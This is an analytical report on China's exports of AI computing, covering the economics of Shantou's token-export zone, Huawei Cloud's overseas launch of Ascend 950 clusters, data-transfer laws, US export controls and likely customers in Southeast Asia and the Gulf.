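People's Daily claims that Shantou can turn a kilowatt-hour of electricity costing 0.5 yuan into tokens worth 11 yuan, or 22 times as much. This ratio is a poor guide to profit because electricity is a minor part of the cost. By Huawei's power ratings, a 950DT in an Atlas 950 draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including its share of the cabinet's power, so its electricity costs about 0.8 yuan per hour. A card that costs 250,000 yuan and lasts four years costs about 7 yuan per hour, nine times as much as the electricity.

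If the new cluster earns 11 yuan per kilowatt-hour, each card brings in about 17 yuan for every hour it is busy. Each card must then be busy more than 40% of the time to cover its own price and electricity, not counting buildings, network lines and staff. At the toy's price, Shantou's current exports of 100 billion tokens a day would bring in about 73 million yuan a year. Recovering 1 billion yuan from that revenue would take nearly 14 years.

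The brokerage Bernstein's estimate is much more favourable. At Chinese purchase prices, it expects a Huawei AI rack to pay for itself in 11.4 months and an Nvidia rack in 18.1, according to 鉅亨網's *#昇騰950DT 新聞*. But the estimate appears in a report on DeepSeek, which has carefully tuned software and plenty of customers. Shantou could approach those results only if most of the registered demand turned into paid use.

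Prices could also fall. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in May, and Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) cites an industry insider who said DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity. This is very unlikely to be true of its service as a whole, since DeepSeek reports revenue of 117.9 yuan per hour for each 950DT. It may be closer to the truth for prompt text that DeepSeek has already processed and stored, for which it charged as little as 0.02 yuan per million tokens.

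Low prices are still Shantou's main selling point. A China Mobile employee told People's Daily that the company charges a third to a half as much as leading international platforms. The Shenzhen toy manufacturer estimates that it saves more than 30% compared with buying computing abroad, while the head of another toy company says foreign models can cost dozens of times as much as Chinese ones. The last comparison is between models, and anyone can run an open Chinese model elsewhere, so the 30% estimate is a better guide to the savings from using Shantou. Part of those savings may come from subsidies, because the city gives out vouchers for computing and tokens.

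### Why China promotes token exports

China Daily's *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (2026), a statement of the policy's aims in a state newspaper, presents token exports as a way to sell Chinese electricity, computing and AI models abroad without shipping anything. Liu Xiaoge, a researcher at the Chinese cabinet's Development Research Center, told the newspaper that token exports could offset some of the risk from tariffs and other trade conflicts. For example, a toy that tells stories is subject to a tariff when it enters the United States, but the stories do not pass through customs.

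Token exports also keep more income in China than a data centre in Jakarta would. Lingang, a free-trade area in Shanghai with similar plans, aims to have customers pay in China so that the tax revenue stays there, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai FTZ's Lingang Special Area to Become Global Hub*. Companies in Lingang have received requests to process cultural data about Angkor for game and film studios, and to run AI services for European and American hardware.

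Shantou is well placed for this trade. Submarine cables landing there provide more than half of China's outgoing submarine bandwidth, according to China Telecom. The city also has offshore wind farms, a large diaspora and liaison offices in more than ten countries. In September the international arms of China's three big telecoms carriers agreed to sell Shantou's tokens through their foreign networks.

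The policy competes with domestic demand for chips. *The AI token takeover in China* (The Business Times, 2026) describes Chinese AI companies facing a choice between raising prices to ration scarce computing and cutting them to win customers. Exporting tokens at low prices uses some of that computing to win market share abroad, though the amount is small for now. *China, long seen as the world's factory* (Deng, 2026) reports that Shantou had about 3,000 PFLOPS for foreign users in September, while the city of Beijing alone aimed to add 50,000 in the second half of 2026.

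### Token factories for Southeast Asia

Other Chinese cities are following the same plan. Runjian, a company from the southern region of Guangxi, launched a "token factory" in July for customers in Southeast Asia. A token factory runs AI models and sells their output, whereas a conventional data centre rents out servers by the hour, according to *Can China's "token factories" ease Southeast Asia's compute squeeze?* (富, 2026) in the state outlet China Economic Net. Customers do not choose the hardware, so a token factory can use Ascend chips, other Chinese chips or a mixture. A project in Wuxi, near Shanghai, uses Chinese chips and aims to sell AI services abroad, according to China Daily.

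Runjian's site is in Nanning, a few hundred kilometres from Hanoi, and has had a dedicated line to Southeast Asia since June. The company signed agreements with partners in Indonesia and Malaysia at the launch, but these do not show how many tokens anyone will buy.

Southeast Asia is short of computing power. Indonesia had about 185 data centres with a combined capacity of 274 megawatts in late 2025, and the government wants more than 2,000 megawatts by 2029. In Vietnam, US export restrictions have lengthened the wait for advanced accelerators from eight weeks to 26. A local company can start buying tokens the same day, without building a data centre or getting an import licence.

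However, buying tokens does not build domestic capacity. An official at Indonesia's planning ministry told China Economic Net that partnerships with China should also train local AI specialists. Several companies in the region, including FPT in Vietnam and YTL in Malaysia, are building their own AI data centres and promise customers that data will never leave the country.

### Sending data to China

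According to 富, buyers first ask where their data goes. A Shantou slogan is that computing goes abroad while data does not leave the country. But a user in Singapore sends their text out of Singapore to a computer in China.

Many countries restrict such transfers, and more are introducing rules that keep certain data in the country. A company that sends personal data from the European Union to China must ensure protection essentially equivalent to that in the EU. Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mainly because TikTok had not shown that European data its staff in China could access had this protection. A company whose toy records children's voices would face particularly difficult questions.

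The operators' main reply is that they do not keep the data. 南方+ reports that Shantou's closed zone does not store users' original data and that only the results leave it. No independent audit appears to support this claim. Keeping no data also conflicts with the cheapest way of running long conversations, which is to reuse stored results from earlier requests. DeepSeek's live service on the 950DT relies heavily on this method. The stored results are the customer's text in processed form, so an operator that deletes everything after each answer gives up the saving.

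Runjian can also install a system on a customer's premises, but the customer then needs its own hardware, which token exports are meant to make unnecessary. The company is working on encryption that would let it process a request without being able to read it. Until that works, the model has to handle the customer's text in readable form.

Chinese authorities can demand data from the operators. Article 35 of China's Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data for national security or criminal investigations, and the National Intelligence Law requires them to support intelligence work. A contract with Tianyima cannot override these laws. Deleting data quickly limits what an operator could hand over later, but it doesn't prevent monitoring of live traffic. American cloud companies must also obey lawful demands from their government,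 so a customer in Jakarta may feel they are choosing between two foreign governments.

Chinese rules on AI content are probably a smaller obstacle. The 2023 measures on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values", apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt those that serve only users abroad. But DeepSeek and other Chinese developers also train their models for the home market, so a model that avoids questions about Chinese politics may still do so when it runs in an export zone.

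### China's rules for foreign data

China has some of the world's strictest controls on sending data abroad, according to Mallesons' *Navigating Data Centre Opportunities Across APAC China*. Without an exception, an operator might need approval to return a foreign customer's own data after processing it.

Under a pilot scheme in Shantou, companies in China process data owned by foreign customers, who use the results abroad. The scheme's name, 来数加工 ("processing incoming data"), recalls the factories that assembled foreign materials for export in the 1980s. By September, 132 companies had permission to take part.

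Since March 2024, China's national rules have exempted companies from the usual data export procedures when they bring personal information from abroad into China, process it and send it out again. The exemption applies only if they add no personal information from China and no "important data", a category that covers information affecting national security or the economy. This helps explain why Shantou separates its zone from the Chinese internet. The separation makes it easier to prove that no domestic data got in, but it doesn't by itself protect foreign customers from the operator.

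The provincial internet regulator also has an interest in the trade's success. It gave official guidance for the September conference where Shantou announced its subsidies, according to 羊城派's *快讯！汕头2026词元出海创新发展大会启幕，探路AI数字贸易出海新赛道* (2026).

### American pressure on customers

Washington has been urging Vietnam to avoid Chinese suppliers of submarine cables, telecoms equipment and AI technology, citing security. *US-backed SEA data cable to pick NEC or Alcatel as supplier* (2026), a Reuters report, says the backers of a planned cable linking Vietnam, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand excluded Chinese bidders and routed it around waters that China claims. The cable should enter service in late 2028. Vietnam has nevertheless given Huawei and ZTE contracts for parts of its 5G network.

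Shantou's publicity also creates a legal problem for token buyers. They are less exposed to the BIS warning of May 2025 if they don't know which chips they are using, but Tianyima and the city advertise the cluster as the first of its kind to use the Ascend 950DT. A customer would have to argue instead that buying a model's output is different from using the chip.

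## 30 November 2026: what the overseas launch offers

TechNode reported on 1 December that Huawei Cloud had opened its Ascend 950 service to customers outside China on 30 November, the date Zhou had promised. These customers can now request a cluster, but Huawei does not appear to have published the regions, prices or contract lengths on offer, or the number of chips it has set aside. It has not named any foreign customers.

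Huawei Cloud announced the "global launch" of AICS on 18 September, ten weeks before customers outside China could use it, according to the *Press Releases* list on its international website. The list's entries on the company's October events in Europe and Brazil promote AI agents, model services and the use of several clouds at once, but don't mention AICS or the Ascend 950.

The most likely cluster sizes are 64 and 1,024 cards, because Huawei sells the underlying hardware in those sizes. The June figure of more than 100,000 cards refers to how far the design can scale. A cluster that big would use more than a quarter of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so no foreign customer is likely to get one.

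AICS may have no list price. When Alibaba Cloud began renting out its own supernode in August, TechRadar called it the only Chinese one that users could rent online without a purchase agreement. Huawei Cloud was already renting out CloudMatrix384 by then, so its customers presumably had to negotiate contracts. If AICS works the same way, two customers could pay quite different prices for the same cluster. Huawei Cloud has little reason to offer discounts while supply is this short.

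### Where the chips probably stand

The best evidence for Ascend 950s in a foreign data centre comes from Bangkok, and it is weak. On 24 July, Huawei Cloud (2026) announced that Agentic Infra, the product family that includes AICS, was "Now Available for Thailand", where the company has three availability zones. The announcement didn't name the chip, and the 950DT was not due on Huawei Cloud even in China until August. It also listed petabyte-scale memory storage for AI agents, but in September Zhou promised what seems to be the same product for early 2027, so "Now Available" evidently did not mean that Thai customers could use the products immediately.

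In August, Huawei launched an "Agentic AI Cloud" in Nigeria to upgrade its local cloud, and advertised that customers' data could stay in the country. That requires some AI hardware in Nigeria, but Huawei didn't say which type. Hong Kong is another possible site, since Huawei Cloud was already running its pay-per-token service there in January 2026.

The best guess is still that most of the chips are in mainland China. Huawei had few 950DT machines in the autumn, and Xu said it supplied only very small amounts abroad. The Shantou cluster also shows that Chinese companies are willing to serve foreign customers from inside China. Since 19 November, Huawei has also needed a BIS licence to ship the chips to Thailand, if US rules cover them.

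For training, the distance is a minor technical problem. A customer with 100 terabytes of training data and a 10-gigabit line can upload everything in about 22 hours and download a 1.3-terabyte checkpoint in 17 minutes. Legal limits on sending data to China are a bigger obstacle. In Thailand, Huawei Cloud offers security zones where customers manage their own encryption keys and administrators can't see their data. A bank in Bangkok should ask whether AICS includes these zones and which country they are in.

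### What the service should cost

A customer can estimate Huawei Cloud's costs from the price of the card. Spread over four years, a 950DT and its electricity cost about 8 yuan per hour at the September quote. If servers, network, buildings and staff add another 50%, the total is about 12 yuan ($1.80) per card per hour, or $1 million a year for a 64-card cabinet and $16 million for 1,024 cards.

Huawei Cloud could charge far more than this. DeepSeek reports revenue of 117.9 yuan an hour from the same card, so a laboratory with similar software and traffic could pay several times the cost and still make money.

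Whether 12 yuan ($1.80) an hour is a good price depends on the job. In DeepSeek's serving business, a 950DT earns 37% as much as the competing chip, probably Nvidia's B200, so its price matches that of a B200 rented for about $4.80 an hour. Training depends more on arithmetic speed, and the 950DT has only 18% of the B200's peak FP8 speed. If both chips reached the same share of their peak, the 950DT would be cheaper for training only if a B200 cost more than about $10 an hour. Huawei advertises AICS for training, but a foreign customer who can rent B200s will find it hard to save money by training on AICS instead.

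Companies that only need answers from a Chinese model can buy tokens instead, including from Huawei. Huawei launched its model service for the Asia-Pacific region in Jakarta on 15 April, according to Malaysian Business' *Huawei Cloud MaaS grand launch across Asia Pacific* (2026). The service includes Zhipu's GLM-5 and charges by use. At 12 yuan per card, a 64-card cabinet costs 768 yuan an hour, which would buy 384 million tokens at the 2 yuan per million that the toy user in Singapore paid. Renting the cabinet would be cheaper only for a customer who needed more than 9 billion tokens a day.

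That is about a tenth of what all of Shantou's customers used per day in the autumn. Few companies outside China and the United States need that much, apart from those that resell tokens or run a very popular app. So the natural customers for AICS are companies that want to train models or run ones that no token service offers.

### Alibaba's supernode

Alibaba's rental is the closest Chinese equivalent. It consists of 64 of the company's own Zhenwu M890 chips, and TechRadar reported that it was available only to users in China. Customers anywhere in the country can presumably rent it, although the article's headline limits it to people who live in Inner Mongolia. That looks like a misunderstanding of Alibaba Cloud's Ulanqab region, which is in Inner Mongolia and is the location of the machines rather than the customers.

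The table compares the two offers. The Huawei column assumes that AICS uses the 96 GB version of the 950DT.

| | Huawei Cloud AICS abroad | Alibaba Cloud M890 supernode |
|---|---|---|
| Who can rent it | Customers outside China | Users in China |
| Location | Not disclosed, probably China | Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia |
| Unit | Probably 64 or 1,024 cards | 64 cards |
| HBM per card | 96 GB | 144 GB |
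| HBM in 64 cards | 6.1 TB | 9.2 TB |
| Link bandwidth per card | 1.68 TB/s, both directions | Up to 0.8 TB/s |
| Public price | None known | None |

Alibaba claims its machine can run a mixture-of-experts model with up to 10 trillion parameters. A model of that size takes up 5 terabytes in a 4-bit format, which leaves about 4 terabytes for users' conversations on Alibaba's machine but only about 1 on Huawei's. Huawei has the faster links, but it's unclear by how much, because TechRadar didn't specify whether Alibaba's figure counts one direction or both. Alibaba's machine also entered daily use earlier, and by August it was running commercial services for two large Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

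None of this helps a customer in Malaysia as long as Alibaba offers the supernode only in China. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of companies that rent out AI chips, lists Thailand, Mexico, Malaysia and the Philippines among the countries where Alibaba has expanded its data centres. But the reviewers could not readily get modern Nvidia chips for testing in most of Alibaba's public regions.

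### Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia and the Gulf

Clouds with Nvidia chips are more serious competitors, and they already have a lot of capacity in Southeast Asia. Some of it is meant for Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, but operators will need BIS licences to serve large Chinese customers like these after 17 February 2027.

If BIS refuses, the operators will have to find other tenants, and could offer Malaysian and Indonesian companies Nvidia chips that were never available to them before. American cloud companies are also exempt from the new licence requirement for bringing chips into Malaysia, Thailand and three other countries. Huawei may therefore have opened its service just as Nvidia capacity in the region becomes easier to rent.

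In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Huawei would need about 265,000 950DTs, three quarters of its estimated output for 2026, to match either company's allotment in peak FP4 speed.

A Gulf company that rented an Ascend cluster would gain little computing power and might put its next American licence at risk. It might still want a small one as insurance against a change of policy in Washington.

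### What the press made of the launch

The launch got little coverage. TechNode gave it three paragraphs, mostly based on Huawei's September announcement. On 2 December the British technology site The Register published *Huawei Cloud starts renting its flagship GPU clusters to the world*. IT Reseller, a Swiss trade magazine, summarised that article the next day and wrote that the rest of the world would "soon" be able to use the clusters, although TechNode had reported that they were already available.

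IT Reseller also repeated the claim that demand is high in Southeast Asia and the United Arab Emirates. Xu named no countries in the September conversation that The Register probably drew on, so The Register must have got the names of the two places from another source or from its own reporting.

Other evidence supports the claim for Southeast Asia. Malaysia is evaluating the 910C for a government-backed AI cloud with a budget of 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to Wang (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. The government had not announced a supplier when Wang wrote in September. There appears to be no comparable public evidence for the Emirates, such as a tender, contract or official statement.

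The suggestion that Russia could benefit is speculation. A Russian company might want an Ascend cluster because Russia can't get American AI chips under sanctions and is on good terms with China, but there is no sign that any Russian company has rented one or that Huawei has offered one. Payment could also be difficult, because Chinese banks risk US sanctions if they handle certain Russian transactions.

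### Who is likely to rent

Malaysia's project shows why interest in Ascend chips may not turn into AICS contracts. The project is meant to keep national data under domestic control, and using a cluster in China would defeat that purpose. Governments that want independence from American suppliers often want independence from Chinese data centres too. Malaysia would be buying hardware rather than a cloud service. At Lockwood's price of $8.2 million for a 384-chip machine, the whole budget would buy 60 machines with about 23,000 chips, so the actual purchase must be smaller.

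Existing Huawei Cloud customers are better prospects. The company says it serves more than 40 government agencies and thousands of businesses in Thailand, and ranks third there by revenue in rented computing infrastructure. A Thai bank that already runs its systems on Huawei Cloud has a contract, an account manager and engineers who know the platform, so it could add a small training cluster fairly easily. It would still have to weigh the BIS warning, as would any customer that needs American banks or suppliers.

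Foreign branches of Chinese companies are perhaps the most likely early customers. Some of them are about to lose the Nvidia chips they rent in Southeast Asia, and their engineers can read Huawei's Chinese documentation. Their parent companies often have Ascend machines already, so part of the software work is done. This is an inference from their situation, and Huawei has not confirmed any such contract. If it is right, some of the service's "overseas customers" will be Chinese companies, as is the case in Shantou.

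### Does the launch weaken American leverage?

Washington can attach conditions to AI chips because few countries have anywhere else to get them. A government that can buy from Huawei instead can refuse those conditions more easily. David Sacks made this argument in May 2025, when he cited Malaysia's short-lived Huawei announcement to defend the decision a week earlier to drop the AI Diffusion Rule. 金角财经 reports that Nvidia warned investors in August 2026 that its difficulties in selling to Chinese data centres were helping competitors win customers and developers. Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser export rules, but its point about developers is sound, because every foreign team that learns CANN makes the next Ascend contract easier to sell.

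Egypt provides the best evidence that even small deals matter. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei bid to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for data centres there, and that the US State Department responded by assembling a rival bid with Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Huawei's bid was tiny by Chinese standards: 中财网 puts two orders by China Mobile at more than 72,000 Ascend cards, about 36 times as many. It still got Egypt a competing American offer, which suggests that a Huawei bid can help a buyer bargain even if the buyer doesn't accept it.

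The best evidence for the opposing view, that the launch is mainly a signal, is Xu's remark that Huawei had no plan to expand fully overseas. A day later, Zhou promised to serve overseas markets "fully" from 30 November, 华尔街见闻 reported. Both used the word 全面 for "fully". The two statements are compatible if any foreign company may apply for a cluster but few will get one.

At a ratio of three 950DTs to one B200, a 1,024-card cluster can do the serving work of about 340 B200s, less than 1% of the 36,000 that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. Even if Huawei allocated 5% of its estimated 2026 output to foreign customers, they would get the equivalent of fewer than 6,000 B200s, too few for any government to replace its American supply.

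No outside expert appears to have published a detailed assessment of the launch, so both views rest on what officials and companies have said and done in related disputes. On that evidence, the second view is more convincing for now. Egypt would have had the chips on its own soil, and they would have kept working whatever Huawei decided later. A customer who rents a cluster in China replaces dependence on Washington with dependence on Huawei, which has promised to put Chinese customers first. Threatening to rent from Huawei would therefore give a country much less leverage in talks with Washington than threatening to buy its chips.

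This could change if Huawei puts large clusters in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes Huawei's ambition to compete worldwide and names Malaysia and Egypt as markets it is exploring. For now, the overseas launch is an inexpensive way to advertise. The cards in a 1,024-card cluster are worth about $38 million at the September quote, and if no foreign customer wants them, Huawei Cloud can rent them to a laboratory in China.
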